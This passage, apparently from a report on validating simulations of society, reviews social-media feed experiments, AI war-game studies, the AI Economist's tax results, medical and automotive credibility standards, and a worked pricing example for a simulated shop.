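The X experiment also shows why a platform's history matters. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that people kept following accounts they had discovered through the algorithm, so switching it off didn't undo its effects. In the simulation, the network of followers formed under whichever feed Larooij and Törnberg were testing. Their chronological condition therefore represents a platform that has always been chronological, while a regulator would be changing an existing one. People who had chosen X's chronological feed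 before the experiment may also have differed from the others in ways that explain part of the asymmetry.

The closest match to favouring posts by political opponents is a Facebook experiment from the 2020 election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the share of content from politically like-minded sources from about 54% to 36% for three months, among 23,377 participants. They found no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes. Users also engaged at a higher rate with the like-minded content they still saw, which agrees with the simulation, where users continued to engage mainly with people like themselves. However, the experiment mostly replaced like-minded content with politically neutral material, so it was a mild test of exposure to opponents. Matching a finding of little effect is also weak evidence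 for a simulation, because a simulation whose users ignored every change would match it too.

The bridging feed has a closer counterpart. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. They tested five algorithms, and two of them rated posts with the same family of software that Larooij and Törnberg used:

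| Algorithm | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|
| Promote bridging posts | Reduction, not statistically significant |
| Promote bridging posts and demote toxic ones | Reduction of 0.042 standard deviations |
| Add news from reliable and varied sources | Reduction of 0.044 standard deviations |
| All five algorithms together | Reduction of 0.027 standard deviations |

The simulation and the experiment both suggest that bridging has a small benefit at best. The experiment can't confirm the simulated rise in connections between political groups, because its main results concern attitudes and time spent online. It also found no significant difference between the two bridging algorithms, so it is unclear whether demoting toxic posts caused the better result.

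Stray and colleagues cite an experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, published in 2025, that demoted polarising posts for ten days and improved people's ratings of the opposing party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In Stray and colleagues' own study, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points. These small effects don't contradict the lack of measurable effects on Facebook in 2020, because Nyhan and colleagues could rule out only effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

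None of these experiments tested hiding follower counts, hiding biographies or favouring posts with few reposts. Stray and colleagues do cite a 2020 experiment that removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds and found no effect on political attitudes. This is weak evidence against Larooij and Törnberg, who consider reposting central to the problem, because their argument concerns how the whole network grows. Removing reshares from some people's feeds leaves the rest of the network almost unchanged.

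All these experiments change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same, so politicians and journalists have no reason to write differently. If a platform rewarded bridging posts in everyone's feed, politicians and journalists might write more of them, or learn to imitate the signs of empathy that the software detects. The Lucas critique therefore applies to field experiments too. A simulation can change the whole platform at once, but its predictions about how people would adapt are the hardest to validate.

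Field experiments can measure drawbacks that a simulation omits. Larooij and Törnberg left open whether a less divisive platform could keep its users. In the 2024 experiment, the new algorithms reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences overall. A company would want to know about these effects before changing its feed, and the simulation couldn't have measured them.

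### One validated change and one recommended change

*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) compared one of its simulated interventions with a field experiment. The study analysed 13,835 simulated users who browsed feeds of 40 real posts from X. In some feeds, two or four extra news posts replaced other posts. In others, the two extra posts appeared near the top or seemed to come from celebrities.

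The field experiment, by Yu and colleagues, had increased the share of news that people saw on YouTube. Because the platforms and measures differed, Li and colleagues divided the increase in news's share of engagement by the increase in its share of the feed:

| | Increase in share of feed | Increase in share of engagement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, two extra posts | 4.93 points | 6.55 points | 1.33 |
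| Simulation, four extra posts | 9.86 points | 10.98 points | 1.11 |
| YouTube experiment | 11.99 points | 16.29 points | 1.36 |

The match between the ratios, which Li and colleagues describe as close, is less impressive when compared with a crude baseline. If simulated users picked posts at random, the share of engagement going to news would rise by as much as its share of the feed, and the ratio would be 1. With four extra posts, the simulated ratio is closer to 1 than to the YouTube ratio, although four posts are the better match for the increase in news on YouTube.

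Their main recommendation concerns a different change, placing two news posts near the top of the feed. This produced 1.62 news interactions per step, compared with 0.36 for four posts placed at random. No comparable human experiment exists, and Li and colleagues advise caution about the size of the effect because 70% of all interactions in unmodified feeds were with the first three posts, whether or not they were news. People also pay more attention to the top of a feed, but they scroll, while a language model receives all 40 posts at once and may give extra weight to text in certain positions. Li and colleagues present their method as a way to choose candidates for human trials. This is a reasonable use, but the match with YouTube doesn't support reordering a real feed.

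### Crisis war games

Militaries have long used war games to explore crises, and language models can now play them quickly and cheaply. In the 2024 study *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same game. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but differed significantly in particular actions and in overall strategy. The results also depended on which model played and whether it simulated the team's discussion before choosing, and the simulated discussions were unrealistically harmonious.

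The models' choices barely changed even when Lamparth and colleagues described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government can't learn from such a simulation how a crisis would change if a more aggressive leader took power, however well the simulation's average choices match the experts'. The researchers publicly urged policymakers to be careful about following strategic advice from AI or letting it act independently.

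In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against one another. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games. No model chose to give in, although some reduced the level of violence. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. Press coverage focused on the 95% figure, and some headlines suggested that AI systems constantly recommend nuclear strikes.

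Those headlines would be fair if the target system were a set of models playing this particular game. They are much weaker as claims about what the models would advise in a real crisis, where the instructions, information and options would differ. Because people did not play the same 21 games, the figure also can't show that the models were more aggressive than human players would have been. Payne argues that such simulations can be a powerful tool for strategic analysis, but only if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning.

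### The AI Economist's taxes

The AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce and Harvard introduced in 2020, is a rare case in which people tested a simulated policy. In its simulated world, AI workers collect materials, trade and build houses, while another AI system sets their income tax. All of them learn by trial and error. The AI's taxes scored 16% higher than taxes based on a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, where the score was economic equality multiplied by productivity.

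The design responds to the Lucas critique by letting the workers learn new behaviour when taxes change. Some learned to alternate between high and low incomes to pay less tax. But they could adapt only in ways the simulated world allowed, which did not include hiring an accountant or moving abroad.

The researchers then had paid participants play a simplified version of the game. With people, the AI's taxes achieved about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez taxes, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. The AI's taxes did better on a welfare measure that gave more weight to people with low incomes. These results are encouraging for a policy designed without human data, since it did not fail when people replaced the simulated workers. But a short online game leaves out most of what matters in a tax system, such as careers, families and elections.

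### Using a simulator without field evidence

Some decisions can't wait for a trial. In March 2020, when the British government was considering CovidSim's results, waiting months for better data would itself have had serious consequences. Experiments on social media can also be slow, expensive and occasionally harmful, as Li and colleagues note, and platforms have restricted researchers' access to data. A flawed simulation should therefore be compared with the other evidence available in time, which may be little more than an expert's guess.

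A simulator can also help researchers decide which policies to test in the field. Suppose 2 of 10 proposed policies would work, and a simulator predicts success for 60% of those that would work and 30% of those that wouldn't. On average, it predicts success for 1.2 of the good policies and 2.4 of the others, so a third of the policies predicted to succeed would work, compared with a fifth of all ten. A researcher who can run three field trials would find about one good policy by testing those predicted to succeed, compared with 0.6 by choosing at random. But the simulator also predicts failure for 40% of the good policies, so it makes sense to test a few of the policies predicted to fail too.

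Simulations are particularly useful for finding possible failures, because a failure can be worth investigating even if it is unlikely. If simulated crowds get stuck at one exit of a stadium, staff can measure that exit. They only need to know that the problem could happen and that they can check for it. A prediction that the stadium will empty in eight minutes needs much more evidence.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, limit their claim in this way. They ask whether benchmarks measure usefulness better when their providers don't disclose the test questions or the weight given to each skill. Their simulation includes six AI developers, a benchmark provider, a regulator, the media, four kinds of funders and 51 groups of customers. Language models can play the organisations' decision-makers, while fixed rules control the customers.

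For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues calculate the gap between an AI system's score and how well it satisfies the customers whose needs are closest to what the benchmark tests. A simplified example with two skills shows how secrecy can help or harm. Suppose an AI system scores 0.9 for coding and 0.5 for safety, and customers weight these skills at 0.4 and 0.6. Their satisfaction is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66.

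| Weight on coding and safety | Benchmark score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark: 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Private benchmark A: 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Private benchmark B: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

In the full simulation, developers also adjust their investment as they learn what the benchmarks reward. Private benchmarks reduced the gap in most cases but widened it in a few, depending on how the weights changed.

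Dave and colleagues describe the simulation as "a hypothesis generator rather than a predictor". They acknowledge that their assumptions partly determine the gap, since they gave benchmarks and customers different priorities from the start. They therefore don't claim that private benchmarks would mislead customers by any particular amount. A benchmark provider could still use the simulation as a reason to check whether its private weights match what users need, and would lose only the effort of checking if the hypothesis proved wrong.

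### Current use and proposed preconditions

Luo and colleagues describe commercial platforms that already sell simulated audiences to predict how people will respond to marketing and product designs. They criticise many of these platforms for relying on proprietary agents with little support for calibration or for measuring uncertainty. A bad prediction about an advertisement may cost a company some sales, but the same product could do more damage if a government agency used it to choose a benefits policy. Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt these simulations slowly, partly because elected officials would have to answer for decisions they couldn't explain.

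They propose three preconditions for using language-model simulations of society in policy:

- **Do not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.** Developers should check them against the experiences that these communities report, as well as historical data, and disclose what the model can't represent.
- **Do not simulate people without their participation.** Affected communities should help choose the scenarios, assumptions and outcomes, and should be able to challenge the interpretation.
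- **Do not simulate without accountability.** The official record should show who made each important choice, someone independent of the organisation that commissioned the simulation should validate it, and affected people should have a way to contest its use.

Some of these requirements could improve accuracy. If past discrimination kept a group out of certain jobs, employment records would make its members look uninterested in those jobs, and a simulation calibrated to the records would contain the same error. People in the group could point out the error. Independent validation also makes it harder for an agency to accept a weak test just because it likes the result.

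But the preconditions set no limit on error and don't require evidence that the simulation predicts the effects of policies, so a simulation could meet all three and still be wrong about the policy in question. These requirements are missing partly because Luo and colleagues are also concerned with misuse, which greater accuracy can make worse. In their example, a simulation of a crowd at a large event could help organisers plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause more harm.

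Suppose a benefits office wants to shorten the deadline for returning a form from 30 days to 14, and its simulation predicts that claimants will reply sooner. Claimants who help with the design might explain that letters often arrive a week late, which the designers had not considered. But they could not reliably say whether 2% or 10% of people would miss the new deadline and lose their payments. To find out, the office could randomly assign some claimants to a 14-day deadline and, if they miss it, continue to pay them until day 30.

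## What counts as adequate validation

The benefits office could settle its question with a trial, but many developers have to decide with much less evidence whether a simulated world is good enough to rely on. Modellers have long disagreed about validation. Rykiel (1996) noted in *Testing ecological models* that some authors called it essential and others called it impossible.

### Can anyone validate a model of an open system?

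In a well-known paper, *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that it is impossible to verify or validate numerical models of natural systems. They were concerned with models that influence public decisions, such as whether a site can safely store nuclear waste. By "verification" they meant proving that a model is true, rather than checking its code.

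Their argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, the premises contain everything that affects the result. Groundwater under a mountain is an open system, because modellers have only patchy measurements of the rock and may have left out something that matters. Every prediction therefore depends on many assumptions besides the main theory. If the prediction fails, modellers may be unable to tell which assumption is wrong. If it succeeds, a different model might have predicted the same thing, or two errors might have cancelled out. Concluding from a successful prediction that the model is true is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. For example, a shop's sales may fall whenever it rains, but a fall in sales doesn't prove that it is raining.

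Matching past data doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five studies that compared models' earlier predictions with what later happened. None of the models had predicted accurately.

They conclude that data can confirm a model only to a degree, so they want modellers to describe how well a model fits particular data instead of declaring it valid. A developer who followed this advice might report that simulated sales came within 8% of real sales in four months out of five, and that simulated complaints did not match at all.

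Oreskes and colleagues call validation impossible, but they also accept that nobody can prove any scientific hypothesis about the natural world. Their argument therefore applies equally to careful and careless simulations and can't help a developer choose between them.

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, agrees that nobody can prove a model true, but she thinks trying to confirm one is usually a mistake too. Modellers normally know from the start that their model is false, because they simplified it on purpose. And people who hear that data have "confirmed the model" may trust other results that were never tested against those data. Parker proposes testing whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose, which a false model can be. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a climate science example in which researchers gave some models less weight, or none, when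 estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

Parker defines two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if certain users, following a certain method in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve the purpose. If an owner uses a model to choose between two AI agents and picks the better one by luck, the model was adequate only in that instance. Developers who plan to use a simulated world repeatedly need it to be adequate for that type of use.

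This definition makes the user's method part of what a validator has to test, because the same software can be adequate with one method and inadequate with another. Suppose a simulated shop is a perfect copy of the real one, agent A earns $20 a day more than agent B on average, and each agent's result varies between runs with a standard deviation of $100. An owner who compares one run of each agent will pick the wrong one about 44% of the time. If she averages 200 runs of each, she will be wrong about 2% of the time.

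Validators can sometimes test adequacy directly by trying the intended use on cases with known answers. If the simulation picks the better agent in all ten earlier pairs, that rules out success rates below about 74% at 95% confidence. Parker adds that the strength of such a test depends on whether the cases were typical, or unusually easy or hard. When direct tests are impossible, validators have to use indirect ones. For example, to test a model of how radioactive material spreads without waiting for a reactor leak, scientists might try it on other materials in other places. If those places have simple terrain and the reactor is surrounded by hills, success there only weakly supports using the model for the reactor.

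Oreskes and colleagues had already questioned adequacy for a purpose. In their notes, they ask who decides what is acceptable, since modellers can relax a criterion until their model passes. They also discuss researchers who defined adequacy as compliance with federal regulations on nuclear waste, which leaves open whether the regulations are adequate. This is a good objection to purposes that modellers choose or change after seeing the results. It has less force if the developer publishes the purpose and the acceptable error before the first run, as Sargent recommends, because others can then challenge either one.

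### How regulators match evidence to risk

Medical regulators have a procedure for deciding how much evidence to require for a model based on its purpose. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published V&V 40, a standard for judging computer models of medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows the same approach in two documents. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is its final guidance on devices. *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (June 2026) adapts concepts from V&V 40 for drugs and implements an international guideline. Both contain recommendations rather than legal requirements.

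The procedure begins with a question about the real world, such as whether an implant will resist fracture under the worst expected load. The developer then describes the model's role in answering it, known as the context of use, and rates two things as low, medium or high:

- **Model influence** is the weight of the model's results compared with the other evidence. In the drug guidance it is generally high if the model is the only evidence.
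- **Consequence of a wrong decision** combines how severe the harm could be with how likely a wrong decision is to cause it.

These two ratings together determine the model risk, which sets how demanding the evaluation must be. If both ratings are high, so is the risk. If they differ, the higher one may determine the risk, and the developer has to justify the choice. Model risk is specific to a particular question, so the same model can be low-risk for one decision and high-risk for another.

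A developer can reduce the evidence needed to validate a simulation by relying on it less. If a company simulates an implant and also bends 50 real ones until they break, an error in the simulation is less likely to lead to a wrong decision.

In an FDA webinar on the device guidance, Pathmanathan (2024) describes nine steps and eight categories of evidence, including checks of the code, laboratory tests and comparisons with patients. Developers break each category into factors and set a target for each factor according to the risk. For the number of physical samples in a laboratory test, the levels rise from one sample, to several but too few for statistics, to a statistically relevant number. Developers explain in advance why the planned evidence would be enough, then reassess once they have the results. V&V 40 has 13 such factors, according to a table in *Recommendations for finite element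 modelling of nickel-titanium stents*.

One of the eight categories is emergent behaviour. RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, reports that the guidance generally treats this as weak evidence compared with validation, although developers of generative simulations often rely on it.

Validation can result in limited approval rather than a simple pass or fail. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* applied the ASME standard and FDA guidance to a model of how artificial knees wear out. It found the model credible for low- to medium-risk uses, and only in one of its operating modes.

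FDA's device guidance doesn't say how much credibility a submission needs, so reasonable reviewers could disagree about the same evidence. It also excludes standalone machine-learning models. The drug guidance includes agent-based models and machine learning. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, a law firm's summary of a 2025 FDA draft, describes the same two ratings applied to AI models. These documents concern medical products, so a developer of a simulated help desk could borrow the method but would not have to.

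Some of the method is hard to transfer to simulated people. Engineers can check code that simulates a metal stent against equations with known solutions. No such equations exist for an annoyed customer, so when a language model plays one, validation depends more on comparisons with real people.

### Virtual tests of automated cars

Regulators of automated driving face a problem closer to that of AI developers, because the system being tested reacts to a simulated world containing other people. In 2022 the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted guidelines for validating automated driving systems that combine virtual tests with track tests, tests on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after the car is on sale. Like these guidelines, the European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles include an assessment of the simulation's credibility.

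Under the UN guidelines, a manufacturer that relies on virtual tests has to assess five properties of its simulation tools:

- capability, meaning what the tools can do and what risks come with using them
- accuracy, or how closely their output matches real data
- correctness, which covers the soundness of the data and algorithms
- usability, including the training and experience that users need
- fitness for purpose, given the roads and conditions in which the car will drive

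The assessment also covers how the manufacturer manages its data and software versions. Tracking versions matters for language-model worlds because their behaviour can change when a supplier updates the model, and a result is hard to check later if nobody knows which version produced it.

Unlike many AI developers, car makers can drive a real car towards a dummy pedestrian on a track, run the same manoeuvre in simulation and compare the braking distances. Validating the simulated behaviour of other drivers is harder, because drivers hired for a track test, like paid role-players in a help-desk test, may not behave like the people they stand in for.

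### Proposals for worlds built on language models

Larooij and Törnberg propose a minimum standard for generative simulations of society, with three parts. Purpose alignment means that the evidence concerns what the researchers claim. External grounding means comparing the simulation with something outside it, such as human data. Robustness means that the result survives reasonable changes to the setup. Each part excludes a different kind of weak study:

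| Invented study | Purpose alignment | External grounding | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that a new feed reduces hostility, and checks that simulated posts read like real ones | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Makes the same claim, and gets the same answer with ten prompts and four language models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Makes the same claim, and matches one field experiment in a single simulated run | Yes | Yes | Not tested |

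A study that satisfied all three parts would meet only a minimum. The standard does not set how close the match must be or account for how serious an error would be, and the medical ratings could help with this. A simulation used to suggest hypotheses and one used to support a law could both satisfy all three parts, but the second should need far stronger evidence for each.

*Position: Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), focuses more on the field as a whole. It warns that people may use unvalidated simulators for important decisions too early, and calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible evaluation protocols. One reason to want these is that modellers usually build each agent-based model for a single study. Larooij and Törnberg note that this makes it difficult to compare models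 or build on earlier findings, and that some published findings from older models turned out to be the result of software bugs. If ten teams simulated the same forum and tried to predict the same withheld month of data, readers could at least see which methods did better.

Wu and colleagues would instead restrict what simulations are used for. They argue that social simulations should mainly aim to explain social patterns and suggest hypotheses, rather than to copy reality in detail or predict it. That suits much of social science, but a company that tests an AI agent in a simulated shop wants to predict how the agent will behave, so it can't avoid the stricter requirements by calling its work exploratory.

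*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute, 2025) recommends combining several kinds of evidence and testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. A pricing agent might start in a simulated shop, then suggest prices for the owner to approve, then set the price of one product, and finally set all the prices. Each stage limits the damage from a wrong decision, so starting it requires weaker evidence than handing over the whole shop at once. Each stage also produces field evidence for the next.

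### Safety factors

When engineers can't predict a load exactly, they design a beam to carry several times the load they expect. Developers can treat simulated results the same way, using a larger safety factor when they have less confidence in the simulation.

Suppose a company will accept wrongful refunds in at most 2% of cases. In earlier trials, the real rate was between one and three times the simulated rate, so the company divides its limit by a safety factor of 3. A new agent then passes only if its simulated rate is below about 0.67%. If the agent works very differently from the earlier ones, the company might choose a factor of 5, which lowers the limit to 0.4%. To show at 95% confidence that the agent meets this limit, the company would need about 750 simulated cases without a wrongful refund, compared with about 150 for the original 2%. Extra simulated cases are usually easy to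 run, but the stricter limit will reject some agents that would have been safe.

A safety factor is only a guess unless it has some basis in field evidence. It also can't correct every kind of error. If simulated customers never lie about their purchases, an agent may make no wrongful refunds in simulation, and a safety factor of five would still give an estimate of zero. A safety factor doesn't help with rankings either, since it leaves the order of the agents unchanged.

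How far a prediction is from the decision threshold matters even without a formal factor, and Pathmanathan recommends that developers consider it. A model with an error of 30% may be good enough when its prediction is a tenth of the threshold, but not when it is nine tenths.

### Objections to stricter standards

The most practical objection is that human participants and field trials are expensive, so a small company that can't afford the full procedure may decide not to test at all. Matching evidence to risk partly answers this objection, because it makes cheap validation acceptable for minor decisions. A rough calculation can set a limit on spending. If an owner has a 20% chance of choosing the wrong agent and the mistake would cost $500, even perfect information is worth only $100. If the mistake would cost $500,000, perfect information is worth $100,000. The calculation should include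 harm to customers and others, or a company will spend too little on preventing mistakes that harm other people.

Critics can also argue that shared standards would come too early. Researchers don't yet know which tests best predict whether a language-model world will give the right answer about a new intervention. If everyone adopts one benchmark now, developers will tune their worlds to it, and it will become calibration data. The makers of a public benchmark also can't foresee every purpose it will serve. Wallis (2026) makes a similar point about microbiome data in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, arguing that when the people who generate data are separate from those who use it, adequacy for purpose may not be a good way to evaluate the data.

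The medical framework avoids fixing the tests too early by standardising the questions developers must answer, but a developer can answer all of them with weak evidence. For language-model worlds, a reasonable compromise would be to standardise what developers report, such as versions, numbers of runs and failed comparisons, while setting pass marks separately for each use. Shared benchmarks could also replace their withheld data regularly.

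Another objection is that developers usually validate their own worlds. They choose the comparison, often benefit from a favourable result and may also sell the AI system. Oreskes and colleagues advise scientists to be suspicious when someone asks them to use a model to validate a predetermined result. The FDA's drug guidance recommends writing the analysis plan before seeing the data or running the analysis, justifying any later changes, and making data and code available to the regulator. These steps make selective reporting harder, but a developer can still plan an easy test, so independent validation is valuable. It is one of the preconditions proposed in 2026 for policy simulations. An independent validator could also keep the comparison data secret until the developer has submitted its predictions.

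The hardest objection to answer is that the evidence expires. A company might spend three months comparing simulated customers with real ones, only for the supplier to withdraw the language model that played them. Different changes affect different parts of the evidence:

- **A new model plays the customers.** Earlier comparisons with people no longer describe the simulation, so the company has to repeat at least some of them.
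- **A new agent takes the test.** The customers are unchanged, but the agent may put them in situations that nobody validated, such as receiving ten offers in an hour.
- **The real business changes.** If a rival closes or the shop attracts older customers, even a simulation that hasn't changed may become inaccurate.

If the company stores and runs the model itself, the simulated customers won't change unexpectedly, though such a model may be less realistic than the newest one. The company can also keep a small set of paired real and simulated cases and rerun the simulated half after every change. If the results change noticeably, it needs new human data. Otherwise, the old evidence is still useful, though a set of 50 or 100 cases will miss small changes.

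### One simulated shop, three uses

The phone charger shop shows how the required evidence depends on the use. The real shop sells 50 chargers a day at $20 that cost it $10 each. The buyers' price sensitivity, e, is unknown but probably between 1.5 and 3. The owner is considering two AI pricing agents. In simulation, agent A settles on a price of $25 and agent B on $17. She also wants a profit forecast to show her bank. A regulator wants to use the simulation to justify a ban on AI agents changing prices more than once a day.

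| Use | Consequence of a mistake | Evidence required | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the two agents | Some lost profit until the owner switches | A price trial that narrows down e | The order of the agents reverses within the range of e that the trial leaves open |
| Forecast profit | A loan the shop can't repay | The same trial, plus a forecast checked against a later month | The forecast range includes the profit needed for repayments, or real profit falls outside the range |
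| Justify the pricing rule | Higher prices or less choice for many shoppers | A simulation with competing sellers, and a randomised trial across markets | The trial can't rule out a benefit too small to justify the rule |

If e is 1.5, A earns about $537 a day and B about $447. If e is 3, A earns $384 and B about $570. The ranking changes when e is about 2, so the owner only needs to know whether e is above or below 2.

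She sells at $18 for 28 days and at $22 for another 28, mixing the days so that a busy week doesn't favour one price. Average sales are 65 a day at $18 and 38 at $22, with a standard deviation of 10 at each price. Since the ratio of sales in the demand rule is (22/18)^e, her estimate of e is

e = ln(65/38) / ln(22/18) ≈ 2.7

with a 95% interval from about 2.1 to 3.2. The whole interval is above 2, so the simulation passes and B ranks first. If the interval had included 2, the simulation would have failed for this use, however realistic its customers sounded.

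Both agents' prices lie outside the range she tested, so the ranking also assumes that the demand rule holds a little beyond that range. She can check this after installing B. The simulation predicts that B will sell about 77 chargers a day at $17. If B sells fewer than 59 a day, it will earn less than the simulation predicts for A, which is about $413 a day, and the owner should reconsider.

**Forecasting.** The same interval for e gives a profit under agent B of $493 to $592 a day, or about $14,800 to $17,800 over 30 days. If the bank needs a monthly profit of $12,000, the forecast is precise enough. If it needs $16,000, the forecast is inadequate, because the true figure could be above or below that.

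The forecast also depends on costs that didn't affect the ranking. Rent of $3,000 a month reduces profit equally under both agents, so the simulation could leave it out when comparing them. But leaving it out of the forecast would make the shop look able to repay a loan when it isn't. The owner should therefore give the bank the forecast range before the month begins and compare it with the accounts afterwards, allowing for ordinary variation in sales.

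The simulation is inadequate for justifying the rule, whatever data anyone collects, because it contains only one shop. The effect of the ban depends on how sellers respond to one another, and an estimate of e from a single shop can't measure that. The regulator needs a simulated market in which competing AI agents can adapt to the ban, for example by keeping the listed price fixed and changing the size of a coupon every hour.

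A mistake would affect many shoppers, so the simulation shouldn't be the only evidence. The regulator could apply the ban to 20 randomly chosen product categories and compare them with 20 others. It should randomise whole categories rather than individual sellers, because a ban on one seller would also affect its competitors in the same category.

Suppose the simulated market predicts that shoppers will save 4%, and the regulator decides in advance that the ban is worth its costs only if they save at least 1%. If average savings vary between categories with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the trial's margin of error is about 1.9 points. A measured saving of 3% would support the ban, because the true saving would probably be at least 1.1%. If the trial measured a saving of 2%, the true figure could be as low as 0.1%, so the regulator would need a larger trial even though the simulation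 correctly predicted a saving in the trial.
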